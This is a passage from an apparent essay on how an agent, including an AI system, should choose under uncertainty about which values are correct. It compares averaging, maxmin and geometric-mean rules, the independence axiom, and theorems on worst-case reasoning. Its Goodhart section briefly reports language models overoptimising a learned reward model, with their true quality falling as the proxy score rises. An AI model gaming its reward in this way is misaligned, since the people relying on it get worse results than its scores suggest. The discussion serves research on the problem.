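
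The case for keeping the Pareto condition is that an agent who violates it acts against every view of value it takes seriously. The condition is more controversial in Harsanyi's own setting. Suppose two people can either have 2 units of well-being each or toss a coin that gives one of them 5 and the other nothing. Each person's expected well-being is higher with the toss, but an egalitarian may prefer the equal division because the toss is certain to leave one person with nothing. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have defended an argument of this kind. (A different fairness objection, which Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces to Peter Diamond in 1967, targets independence.)

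The egalitarian argument is much weaker when v1 and v2 are value specifications. A person who ends up with nothing is badly off whatever happens to the other person, but if v1 is correct, an option's score of 0 under v2 harms nobody. Another reply applies even to societies. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about how an AI system should combine people's values, warns against applying intuitions about distributing goods to distributing utility. Most people think a rich person gains less from an extra $100 than a poor person does, but utility numbers already include that difference.

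### Unlikely specifications with huge stakes

Averaging can let a very improbable specification determine the choice. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.001 in a third specification, v3, and divides the rest equally between v1 and v2. Under v3, D is worth 10,000 and the other options are worth nothing. D now averages about 12 and C still averages about 3. The agent therefore chooses D, even though it had the lowest average of the four options under v1 and v2 alone.

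v3's ranking of lotteries would be the same if D were worth 1 under it instead of 10,000, so the agent needs some other reason for thinking that D matters 2,000 times as much under v3 as A does under v1. Different ways of normalising the scales give different ratios, and some would prevent v3 from dominating.

If the comparison is sound, the agent is like a homeowner who insures against a fire with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Ignoring v3 because its probability is below some cutoff would violate the Pareto condition, since the agent would be indifferent between two options that differ only under v3. Using v3 only to break ties would violate continuity, for the same reason as in My Favourite Theory. A cutoff also makes the choice depend on how the agent counts specifications. If the agent treats slightly different versions of v3 as separate specifications, each may fall below the cutoff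 even though their combined probability is well above it.

Maxmin does not avoid the problem either. With v3 included, the lowest value is 0 for each of A, B and C, and 2 for D. If the agent must choose one of the four without randomising, it will choose D under maxmin at any positive credence in v3, even if D is worth only 2 under v3.

The objection still exposes a practical weakness of averaging. D beats C whenever the credence in v3 is above 1 in 10,001. An agent that cannot tell whether its credence is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 does not know which option has the higher average value.

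### Aversion to value risk

Averaging is also neutral towards the risk of having the wrong values. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls disagreed about how to handle a similar risk, in which one doesn't know which member of society one will turn out to be. Harsanyi argued for maximising expected utility, and Rawls argued for maximin (also called maxmin). Dietrich and Jabarian note that this debate can be read as one about uncertainty over values.

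In Dietrich and Jabarian's example, an agent gives equal credence to two risk-averse specifications. One option leads for certain to an outcome worth 4 under one specification and 0 under the other. The alternative is a lottery with an even chance of an outcome worth 4 under both and an outcome worth 0 under both. Either way, the agent has an even chance of ending up with 4 or 0. Because both specifications are risk-averse, the lottery is worth 1 under each instead of 2. The usual form of averaging therefore scores the lottery at 1 but the certain outcome at 2. It penalises risk about facts but not about values, even though the agent is sure that risk aversion is correct.

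They describe three other ways to take an expected value. The agent can average the values of the final outcomes, which ignores every risk and scores both options at 2. It can ask how each specification would evaluate an even chance of 4 or 0, whatever the source of the risk, which scores both at 1. Or it can penalise only risk about values, which scores the certain outcome at 1 and the lottery at 2. All four methods agree if every specification values a lottery at the expected value of its outcomes, as v1 and v2 do.

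Risk-averse specifications can also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but whether the agent does too depends on which numbers it averages. If both specifications rank lotteries by the expected square root of value, an even chance of 4 or 0 is as good as a certain value of 1, because its expected square root is 1. An agent that averages the square roots scores both of Dietrich and Jabarian's options at 1 and satisfies independence. An agent that averages the values instead scores the certain outcome at 2, and an outcome with the reverse profile, (0, 4), also at 2. A coin toss between these two outcomes is worth only 1 under each specification, so the agent strictly prefers not to toss, which violates independence just as a strict preference for tossing does.

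The axioms therefore permit aversion to value risk when the specifications themselves are risk-averse. If v1 and v2 ranked lotteries by expected square roots, both would rank D above the toss between A and B. An averaging agent could then choose D without violating the Pareto condition, but it cannot add caution that the specifications do not share.

The example also raises the question of whether utility measures value. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies numbers that represent a ranking of lotteries, and Harsanyi took these numbers to measure how good things are. Amartya Sen objected that many other sets of numbers represent the same ranking. Dietrich and Jabarian side with Sen, while Riedener defines differences in value by how they count in choices under uncertainty. The disagreement affects whether an agent that averages the utilities is maximising expected value or only expected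 utility, but not whether it satisfies the axioms.

### Optimising the wrong proxy

Some AI researchers want to abandon averaging because of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which a language model's score on a learned reward model kept rising during training, while its score on a more reliable reward model first rose and then fell. One response is to train the language model to maximise the lowest score it gets from any plausible reward model, instead of the average score.

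Stuart Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* argues that expected utility can handle the problem if the agent includes everything it knows about its uncertainty. In his example, an AI system has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. It knows five that people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Spending has diminishing returns, so 200 units raise a variable to about 14. If the system maximises the mean of the five known variables, it spends 200 on each and ignores the rest. If it maximises the expected mean of all 105 variables that people care about, it also spends some of the budget on the uncertain ones. With square-root returns and equal costs, the uncertain variables would receive about two thirds of the budget because there are so many of them.

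Armstrong then makes some of the uncertain variables take 40 times as many resources to improve. The system almost gives up on these, although people probably care about several of them. To correct this, he changes the utility function to the lowest value among whichever of the 105 variables matter. This represents the belief that human value is fragile, meaning that losing one important thing can ruin everything else. The system now raises all the easier variables equally. Once about 40 variables are harder to improve, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, so the system has to protect every variable.

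This minimum is compatible with both the axioms and the Pareto condition, unlike the minimums in the table above. Under each specification, which covers a different possible set of 105 variables, the worst-off variable in the set determines the value of the outcome. The agent averages over these specifications in the usual way.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong generalises the argument. Anyone who takes a minimum over utility functions needs a reason to expect good results from it, and can use that reason to improve the average instead. If the average would risk some disaster, the designer should ask how bad the disaster is and how much value is worth giving up to avoid it. An agent that maximises a strict minimum cannot make this trade, because if one essential variable is already negative, it would sacrifice any amount of other value for a tiny chance of making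 that variable positive. Wang and colleagues found that excessive caution can reduce performance in practice. In their tests, worst-case training reached a peak score of 0.79 on the more reliable reward model, compared with 1.20 for a standard training method.

Armstrong accepts that averaging fails if the agent leaves out an important variable. A system whose specifications include only economic output and human survival will not protect happiness, however it combines them. Averaging may also fail if the agent puts a variable in the wrong category, for instance by treating something essential as one of many goods it can trade away.

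*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong's earlier posts, adds that Bayesian methods are not always calibrated: events they give a 70% probability may not happen 70% of the time. An averaging agent has already corrected, by its own credences, for every error it can foresee. If those credences are wrong, the option with the highest average may be the one whose value the agent has overestimated most.

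A commenter on Armstrong's 2021 post describes an opponent who hides landmines along a driver's possible routes. The driver cannot assign fixed probabilities to the mines' locations, because the opponent places them with the driver's strategy in mind. The same could happen with values if an opponent learned the agent's policy and then chose which specification would apply. Against such an opponent, the agent should expect each option to yield its lowest value, so tossing a coin between A and B would be better than choosing D, provided the opponent had to choose before the coin landed.

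## The independence axiom and the preference for a coin toss

An agent that is unsure whether v1 or v2 is correct may strictly prefer tossing a coin between A and B to choosing either, even with no opponent to outwit. That preference violates independence. Economists and philosophers have argued since about 1950 over whether violating independence is irrational, mostly using examples about money or fairness between people. Some of their arguments apply better than others to uncertainty about values.

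### Independence, betweenness and convexity

Let p, q and r be any lotteries and α any probability above 0. Independence requires that

if p ranks at least as high as q, then αp + (1 − α)r ranks at least as high as αq + (1 − α)r.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom. According to *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995), von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed classes of equally ranked lotteries instead of single lotteries. This assumes that replacing a lottery with another from its class doesn't change how a mixture ranks. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit versions of the axiom in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud explained in 1952 where the original theory had assumed it.

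Maxmin violates this axiom by turning the tie between A and B into a strict preference for the toss over B. It can also reverse a strict preference. It ranks D, at (2, 2), above B, at (0, 5). If we mix each half and half with A, the mixture with D has the profile (3.5, 1) and the mixture with B has (2.5, 2.5). Maxmin ranks the mixture with B higher, by 2.5 to 1, because B does well under the specification that gives A nothing.

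Two weaker axioms apply only to mixtures of two equally ranked lotteries. Betweenness requires the mixture to rank equally with both lotteries. Convexity requires only that it rank at least as high as both. Independence implies betweenness, which implies convexity, so an agent can give up independence and keep both of the others, or only convexity.

The difference shows on a graph with value under v1 on one axis and value under v2 on the other. The profiles that an averaging agent ranks equally form parallel straight lines. Betweenness still requires straight lines but, as *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) explains for lotteries in general, they need not be parallel. Maxmin's lines are L-shaped, with a corner where the two values are equal, so a straight line from A to B passes through better profiles.

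Disappointment aversion, a theory by the economist Faruk Gul, satisfies betweenness but not independence. It gives extra weight to outcomes that are worse than the lottery as a whole. Suppose an agent counts such outcomes double and starts from the averages at equal credences, which are 2.5 for A and B, 3 for C and 2 for D. A then ranks equally with a lottery that yields C with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3, since

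(⅔·3 + 2·⅓·2) / (⅔ + 2·⅓) = 2.5.

A and B both score 2.5, so independence requires them to stay equal after each is mixed half and half with D, but A's mixture scores 2.17 and B's scores 2.20. A toss between A and B also scores 2.5, because neither outcome is disappointing, so this agent has no reason to toss the coin even though it violates independence. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) places disappointment aversion in a wider class of betweenness rules, all of which have straight indifference lines.

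Convexity allows the agent to prefer the toss. Maxmin satisfies it, and so does a rule proposed by Scott Garrabrant that ranks each option by the geometric mean of its expected values. For two equally weighted specifications, this is the square root of the product of the two expected values. An optimist who ranks options by their highest expected value violates even convexity.

| Rule | A | B | Fair toss | Independence | Betweenness | Convexity |
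|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disappointment aversion | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maxmin | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Highest value | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | No | No | No |

A strict preference for tossing is thus a more serious departure from expected utility than the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain million euros to a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Replacing an 89% chance of one million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options of the first pair gives the second pair, so independence requires the same choice in both pairs. Betweenness does not require this, as Cerreia-Vioglio (2009) points out in *Maxmin Expected Utility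 on a Subjective State Space*.

### Branches that do not occur

The traditional argument for independence is that a lottery yields only one of its prizes. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has a right shoe, but von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that the alternatives in a mixture are "mutually exclusive", so neither can make the other more valuable. Paul Samuelson was slow to accept the axiom. Fishburn and Wakker report that Savage first persuaded Samuelson with an argument about betting, and that Samuelson then found the point about mutual exclusion more convincing.

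The HET Website's *The Early Debates* illustrates the independence axiom with two travel agencies. One offers a chance of a ticket to Paris, and the other offers the same chance of a ticket to London. Both also offer the same chance of London theatre vouchers. A customer who gets the vouchers doesn't get a plane ticket, so anyone who prefers Paris to London should still choose the first agency, even though the vouchers may seem to make the London agency more attractive.

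*On The Independence Axiom*, a post that set off a long online debate in 2026, overlooks this point. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians found they could drop without contradiction. One of its examples is a choice between a safe and a risky gamble, each mixed with the same third prize. The post argues for taking the risky gamble if the third prize is ten million euros and the safe one if it is five euros, because ten million is a safety net. But in a mixture, a person receives the ten million only if the gamble does not take place, so it cannot make up for losing the gamble. A commenter added that people in the Allais paradox do the opposite, choosing the safer option when the shared prize is large.

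The argument from mutual exclusion applies equally to uncertainty about values. Suppose the coin lands heads, so the agent gets A, and v2 is correct. The outcome is worth nothing, even though tails would have led to something worth 5. A split budget is different because both halves of the money get spent and both have results whichever specification is correct, whereas mixing A and B by a coin toss gives the agent only one of them.

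The toss does offer something else, however. If the credence in v1 is c, then A has probability c of being worth 5 and B has probability 1 − c. A fair toss has probability

½·c + ½·(1 − c) = ½,

whatever c is. An agent that cannot decide whether c is 0.3 or 0.7 can therefore exchange an unknown probability for a known one. The exchange lasts only until the coin lands, because an agent that then holds A is back to the unknown probability c. Someone who evaluates whole plans may still think it worthwhile, while someone who accepts the argument from mutual exclusion will not. An agent with a definite credence of one half gains nothing either way, since A already gives it an even chance of 5. Being unsure about values is therefore not enough to justify the toss on this ground. The agent must also be unsure what its credences should be.

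### Reasons to toss the coin

Cerreia-Vioglio argues that randomising can be sensible for someone who does not know what the outcomes are worth. He imagines a choice between x and y, where x is valuable if y is not and vice versa. A cautious person expects to get the less valuable one if they choose x or y outright. A coin flip could also give them the less valuable one, but it leaves open the possibility of the better one. Cerreia-Vioglio thinks such cases are common. The effects of an environmental policy may be clear, for example, while their economic value is not. He also proves that any complete, transitive and continuous ranking that satisfies convexity can be represented as a form of worst-case reasoning.

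This explains why a pessimist would toss the coin, but it does less to justify pessimism. The pessimist expects A to be worthless if they choose A, which requires a credence in v1 close to 0, and B to be worthless if they choose B, which requires a credence close to 1. Both expectations make sense against an opponent who reacts to the agent's choice, but that choice does not affect which values are correct. A defender of pessimism has to say that the agent has no single credence in v1 and that it is reasonable to guard against every credence the agent cannot rule out.

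Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi appeals to fairness instead. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate it with a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The outcome is equally good whichever patient receives the kidney. Many people nevertheless think it better to hold a lottery than to give the kidney to either patient outright, because the lottery gives both what Diamond called a "fair shake". Bradley and Stefánsson show that this judgement violates a condition they call State Dominance, under which two alternatives are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the uncertainty turns out. The lottery and the direct gift both end with one patient receiving the kidney, and it does not matter which. The judgement violates betweenness for the same reason.

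Diamond's objection is persuasive because each patient has a claim to the kidney, and the patient who loses the toss still had a chance at it. A value specification has no claims. If v1 is correct, giving v2 an even chance of determining the outcome only halves the probability of getting the 5 units that A would provide. The agent may owe fairness to people who hold v1 and v2, such as two users of the same AI system, but then it is choosing for them and Diamond's argument applies directly.

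Bradley and Stefánsson consider another way to justify the lottery. A half chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of getting one, and a planner who adds up each option's worth to the two patients would then prefer the lottery. A similar explanation could work for A and B. If v1 valued a half chance of A at 3 instead of 2.5, and v2 did the same for B, the toss would have the profile (3, 3), and averaging would rank it above A and B. The agent would have a preference for tossing that both specifications shared, but neither would still value lotteries at their expected value.

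Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. Bob then learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They plan to move to California if Bob gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the chance of California already benefits Bob so much. If California is worth 10 to Bob and 1 to Alice, the following illustrative numbers produce this pattern under Garrabrant's rule.

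| Plan | Value to Bob | Value to Alice | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.4 | 3.39 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 1 | 2.97 |

Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reverses their ranking, so the couple violate independence. The argument from mutual exclusion also seems to apply to them, since if the job falls through, Bob gives up Boston because of a benefit he never received. Garrabrant accepts this because he thinks a preference for fairness can depend on what would have happened in other possible futures. The couple might not stick to their plan after the job fell through, and someone might then be able to exploit them, but these are questions about choosing over time.

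Critics of the example have suggested that Bob could get Boston and compensate Alice. Garrabrant assumes that no efficient compensation is possible, which is why he made the decision so large. For an agent choosing between A and B, the compromise C serves as compensation, and even maxmin and the geometric mean favour a coin toss only when C is unavailable.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, built on Garrabrant's argument in 2025. He imagines merging Alice and Bob into one agent. Each cares only about how much cake they get and values every slice as much as the last. If the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to Alice, gives it all to Bob, or is indifferent about who gets it. In the last case, the smallest incentive could tip it either way. Alice and Bob would rather toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser cannot strictly prefer the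 toss to both of its outcomes. The loser would also have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Ngo suggests thinking of agents as coalitions whose members agree on procedures that none of them gains by subverting, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose.

The cake example shows that a weighted sum can be a poor contract between parties, but it is weaker evidence that a single agent should violate independence. Alice and Bob could toss the coin first and then build an agent that maximises the winner's utility, and that agent would satisfy all four axioms. Ngo thinks an agent's own goals can compete and bargain much as separate agents do. If v1 and v2 are goals of that kind, each may need a share of control before it will cooperate. If they are instead hypotheses about what is valuable, no bargain is needed, and the agent only has to decide how likely each is to be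 correct.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Defenders of independence usually reply to such examples by describing the outcomes in more detail. The philosopher John Broome is the best-known proponent of this reply to Diamond. Receiving a kidney after a fair lottery is a different outcome from receiving it as a favour, and if the first is better, a planner who maximises expected utility can prefer the lottery. The couple can likewise treat moving to Atlanta after losing the California job as a different outcome from moving there without ever having had a chance at that job. In the debate over *On The Independence Axiom*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley defended the Allais preferences this way. Winning nothing is more disappointing when it had only a 1% chance of happening, and the extra disappointment makes it a different outcome.

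The post's author replies that this makes independence unfalsifiable, because a sufficiently detailed description can explain away any violation. Violations of transitivity can be explained away in the same manner. In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle unless we count staying at home when he could have gone to Rome and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering as different outcomes. Any other cycle can be removed by drawing the same kind of distinction.

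Philosophers have proposed principles for when two outcomes count as different. *Can redescriptions of outcomes salvage the axioms of decision theory?* finds that these principles do not fix the main problems with redescribing outcomes, one of which is logical triviality. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that Diamond's example calls for careful descriptions but doubt that every way of adding detail avoids contradiction. Expected utility theory requires the agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one certain to yield "A after a fair toss". Such a lottery is contradictory, because a fair toss is not certain to yield A.

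The Pareto condition limits redescription when an agent hedges between value specifications. Suppose that v1 and v2 score only what happens and ignore how the agent chose it. A then scores 5 on v1 and 0 on v2 whether or not it follows a toss, so the condition requires the agent to rank the two versions of A equally. An agent can satisfy independence by giving A a higher utility when it follows a toss, but this adds a value that neither specification contains.

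Redescription is legitimate when the specifications themselves assign value to the procedure. If each adds 1 unit for a fair toss, A after a toss has the profile (6, 1) and B after a toss has (1, 6). The toss then averages 3.5, which is more than A, B or even C, and an averaging agent can choose it without violating any axiom. The agent may distinguish two outcomes only if at least one of its specifications gives them different values. This restriction keeps independence from becoming empty, because a maxmin agent whose specifications assign no value to procedure still violates the axiom.

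*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a sequel to the post, separates two questions that the debate had conflated. The first is how to evaluate a probability distribution over outcomes. The second is which distribution to use, and in particular whether to evaluate a policy before or after learning something. The sequel maintains that rejecting independence does not by itself make an agent inconsistent. Maxmin supports this, since it ranks every lottery without cycles. But a consistent ranking can still be a bad one, so this does not settle whether an agent should prefer the toss.

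### Experiments on mixing

People often violate betweenness as well as independence. Camerer and Ho tested betweenness and reviewed nine earlier studies in *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994). According to Cerreia-Vioglio's summary of their review, almost all of the twenty experiments found consistent violations. In half of them, most violations were in the direction that convexity allows, with people liking mixtures at least as much as their parts. The evidence is therefore stronger against indifference to mixing than for a general preference for mixing.

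Later experiments let people choose the mixture. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, found that many people's choices of mixtures were systematically inconsistent with expected utility. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva gave subjects a list of questions in which they could choose either of two options or randomise between them. Most subjects randomised in most questions.

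These results do not show that the preference is rational. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizable fraction of people randomise even when one option is better under any standard of risk they apply, which caution about values cannot justify. Some of them changed their behaviour after an intervention. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) trace deliberate randomising to indifference, hedging and an inability to rank the options. Only hedging involves a strict preference for the mixture. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney objects that earlier experiments could not distinguish between the leading explanations.

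The way experimenters present a mixture also affects people's choices. Camerer and Ho found that violations were less systematic when they showed the mixture in compound form, as a gamble whose prizes are other gambles, than when they gave only the final probabilities. An agent deciding whether to toss a coin between A and B faces the compound form.

Liking mixtures is also different from disliking risk. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) tests whether a person's choices between lotteries fit any convex ranking, and separately whether they fit one that also favours less spread-out lotteries. Its results suggest that convex preferences and risk aversion need not go together. The subjects in these experiments mostly chose between sums of money, and they presumably knew that more money was better. An agent choosing between A and B does not know which outcome is better, so even a complete explanation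 of the subjects' choices would not show how it should choose.

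## Maximising the worst case

An agent that uses maxmin violates independence, because it prefers a coin toss between A and B to either option. It does satisfy weaker axioms, which economists have identified. The best-known theorem about them concerns an agent that is unsure of its credences. A later theorem does not require credences and applies directly to an agent that is unsure how much outcomes are worth.

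### A set of credences

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each hold 100 balls, some red and some black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the proportions in the other. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions. No single probability explains this, because indifference between the colours in the unknown urn implies a probability of one half for each, which would make the two urns equally good.

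*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) explains the preference by giving the agent a set of probability distributions instead of one. Suppose the agent thinks that between 40% and 60% of the balls in the unknown urn are black, and values each bet at the least favourable percentage. A bet on either colour is then worth $40 with the unknown urn and $50 with the other.

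Applied to value specifications, this rule scores an option at

min over p in P of Σ p_i·v_i,

where P is the set of credences the agent considers reasonable and v_i is the option's expected value under specification i. If the credence in v1 could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the scores are as follows.

| Option | Value profile | Average at credence 0.2 in v1 | Average at credence 0.8 in v1 | Score |
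|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | (0, 5) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fair toss between A and B | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Only the two ends of the range matter, because an option's average changes at a constant rate as the credence rises. A range from 0 to 1 gives plain maxmin, which scores A and B at 0, and a range containing a single credence gives averaging.

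Narrowing the range of credences to 0.2 to 0.8 also makes the agent satisfy the Pareto condition, because every credence in the range gives both specifications some weight. Plain maxmin violates the condition by ranking (5, 0) and (4, 0) equally, but with the narrower range these profiles score 1 and 0.8. The agent still violates independence, since it strictly prefers the toss to either A or B.

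### The axioms that replace independence

Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two axioms, certainty independence and uncertainty aversion. They keep Anscombe and Aumann's other axioms: weak order, continuity, monotonicity and non-triviality. For value specifications, monotonicity is reasonable only if the outcomes are amounts of value on a common scale, so that C counts as a constant act.

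Certainty independence requires that mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Mixing A half and half with C gives the profile (4, 1.5), and mixing B with C gives (1.5, 4). Both mixtures score 2, so the tie remains. C contributes the same amount at every credence, so the credence that was worst for A is still worst after mixing.

Mixing D and B with A still reverses their ranking, as it does under plain maxmin. Certainty independence permits this because A is not constant. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that full independence ignores hedging. They also argue that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

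Uncertainty aversion, the convexity axiom applied to acts, requires a mixture of two equally ranked acts to rank at least as high as either. The agent satisfies it here and strictly prefers the mixture, because A and B each score 1 and the mixture scores 2.5.

Neither axiom implies the other. The geometric mean satisfies uncertainty aversion but violates certainty independence. It ranks (9, 1) equally with C, since both have a geometric mean of 3. Mixing each half and half with D breaks the tie, because the mixtures are (5.5, 1.5), which scores 2.87, and (2.5, 2.5), which scores 2.5. An optimistic agent that scores options at their highest average over the set satisfies certainty independence but violates uncertainty aversion, because it scores A and B at 4 and the toss at 2.5.

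Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) proved that a ranking satisfies all these axioms if and only if it orders acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. The set is unique, and the utility function is unique except for its zero and unit.

A graph of value under v1 against value under v2 shows where the set of credences comes from. By uncertainty aversion, the profiles that rank at least as high as A form a convex region, so there is a straight line through A with the whole region on one side. For the agent in the table, that line is 0.2·v1 + 0.8·v2 = 1, and its slope corresponds to a credence of 0.2 in v1. The credences from all such lines make up the set. Certainty independence ensures that the same set works for the whole graph.

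If the agent's utility equals the amount of value, an observer can find the range of its credences in v1 from two comparisons. The agent ranks A, which yields 5 units if v1 is correct, equally with a certain 1 unit, so its lowest credence in v1 is 1/5. It also ranks B, which yields 5 units if v2 is correct, equally with a certain 1 unit, so its lowest credence in v2 is 1/5 and its highest in v1 is 4/5.

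The axioms allow a range of any size, but stronger axioms can determine the size. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) derives the plain minimum for three or more states by adding two conditions, state symmetry and independence of irrelevant information. Together they make the ranking of acts with definite outcomes depend only on each act's best and worst outcomes.

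Three specifications, with options worth either 1 or 0 under each, are enough to show why this leads to the plain minimum. An option worth 1 under only one specification has the same best and worst outcomes as an option worth 1 under two, so both must have the same score, c. The lowest credence the agent allows in any specification is then c, and the highest is 1 − c. When one specification has a credence of 1 − c, the other two share the remaining c, but each must have at least c, so c must be 0. The agent must therefore allow complete certainty in each specification, and anyone who finds such credences unreasonable must reject one of the added conditions.

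### When the coin lands

Uncertainty aversion justifies tossing a coin only if one also assumes that it makes no difference whether the coin or the state is resolved first. In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, a mixture of two acts yields a lottery within each state, so the state is resolved first and the coin second. An agent choosing between A and B would instead toss the coin first and then hold one of them, each of which scores 1. If it values the toss at the average of those two scores, the toss is also worth 1 and the agent gains nothing from it.

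The uncertainty aversion axiom can be stated without coins. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels*, by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues, replaces random mixtures with outcomes of intermediate utility, so that a half-and-half mixture of two outcomes is a third outcome whose utility lies midway between them. Mixing A and B this way gives an act that yields 2.5 units for certain under each specification. The axiom then requires only that the agent like evening out value across specifications, as a compromise such as C does. The argument that a coin yields just one of its prizes no longer applies.

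Caution can also lead to the same rule from a different starting point. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability distribution in a set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's. In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (2015), Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva describe the principle that connects the two, which is to choose the constant act when in doubt.

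In the example, A is at least as good as a guaranteed amount at every credence from 0.2 to 0.8 only if that amount is 1 unit or less. Any larger amount is better than A at some of these credences, so a cautious agent takes it. For example, the 2 units that D offers are better than A at credences below 0.4 and worse at credences above 0.4. A therefore ranks equally with exactly 1 unit, which is its score under maxmin. The argument still needs a justification for the principle of caution, since an agent could equally well resolve its doubts by averaging over the range.

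### A set of utility functions

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem requires preferences over acts that most agents can never choose, such as the matching act. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, avoids this by using only ordinary lotteries over outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. The theorem supposes that there is a best outcome, meaning one that the agent ranks at least as high as every lottery. In Cerreia-Vioglio's restatement, the ranking must be complete, transitive and convex, and it must meet two further conditions:

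- Continuity: for any lottery q, the lotteries that rank at least as high as q form a closed set, and so do those that rank no higher. A sequence of lotteries at least as good as q can therefore never converge to one that is worse.
- Best-outcome independence: mixing two lotteries with the best outcome, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

A ranking with a best outcome meets these conditions if and only if it orders lotteries by

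min over v in W of E[v],

where W is a closed, convex set of utility functions that all give the best outcome the same value.

Plain maxmin over v1 and v2 fits the theorem. C is the best outcome because both specifications value it at 3 and no lottery over the four options has a minimum above 3. The specifications don't have to rank the best outcome first, and v1 ranks A above C. Best-outcome independence works for the same reason as certainty independence. Every function in W assigns C the same value, so mixing with C adds the same amount to each expected value and offers no hedge.

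Without C, the theorem no longer applies, although the agent can still use maxmin. The toss between A and B then ranks above each outcome on its own, so there is no best outcome. A theorist could restore a best outcome by adding an imaginary one that all the specifications value equally and highly enough.

Maccheroni interprets the agent as a conservative person whose evaluation of the outcomes is unclear, and who acts as if they judged each option by the lowest of many expected utilities. This describes value uncertainty directly, without treating specifications as states. But the theorem shows only that the agent behaves this way. The functions in W need not be hypotheses about what is valuable, and the agent assigns them no probabilities. So an agent that becomes 99% confident in v1 changes its choices only if it also changes W.

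The theorems of Gilboa and Schmeidler and of Maccheroni agree on lotteries over A, B, C and D. Each credence in v1 gives a mean utility function, as it did under averaging. A credence of 0.2 gives a function that values A at 1, B at 4, C at 3 and D at 2, while a credence of 0.8 swaps the values of A and B. For a set P of credences,

min over p in P of Σ p_i·E[v_i] = min over p in P of E[Σ p_i·v_i],

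so taking the worst credence is the same as taking the worst mean utility function. An average of two credences from the range is also in the range, which makes the corresponding set of mean functions convex. All of these functions value C at 3, as Maccheroni's theorem requires.

We therefore cannot tell from the agent's choices among ordinary lotteries what it is unsure about. It may think the credence in v1 lies between 0.2 and 0.8, or it may have no credences and be unsure which of the two mean functions is right. The two theories differ on the matching act, which yields A if v1 is correct and B if v2 is. This act scores 5 in Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework but does not exist in Maccheroni's.

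*Single-crossing dominance* (2019) treats both kinds of uncertainty within a wider family of rules, in which an agent judges each option by its worst evaluation across a set of expected-utility preferences. If the preferences differ only in their beliefs, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If they differ only in their utility functions, the agent puts their evaluations on a common scale before taking the worst.

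### Putting the evaluations in common units

Cerreia-Vioglio's theorem drops the best outcome and the independence condition attached to it. For finitely many outcomes, a ranking that is complete, transitive, convex and continuous along mixtures orders lotteries by

u(L) = inf over v of U(E_v(L), v),

where E_v(L) is the expected value of lottery L under v. The infimum, written inf, is the minimum when there is one and otherwise the greatest lower bound. The function U turns each expected value into a number that the agent can compare with the others, and the lowest of these numbers is the lottery's score.

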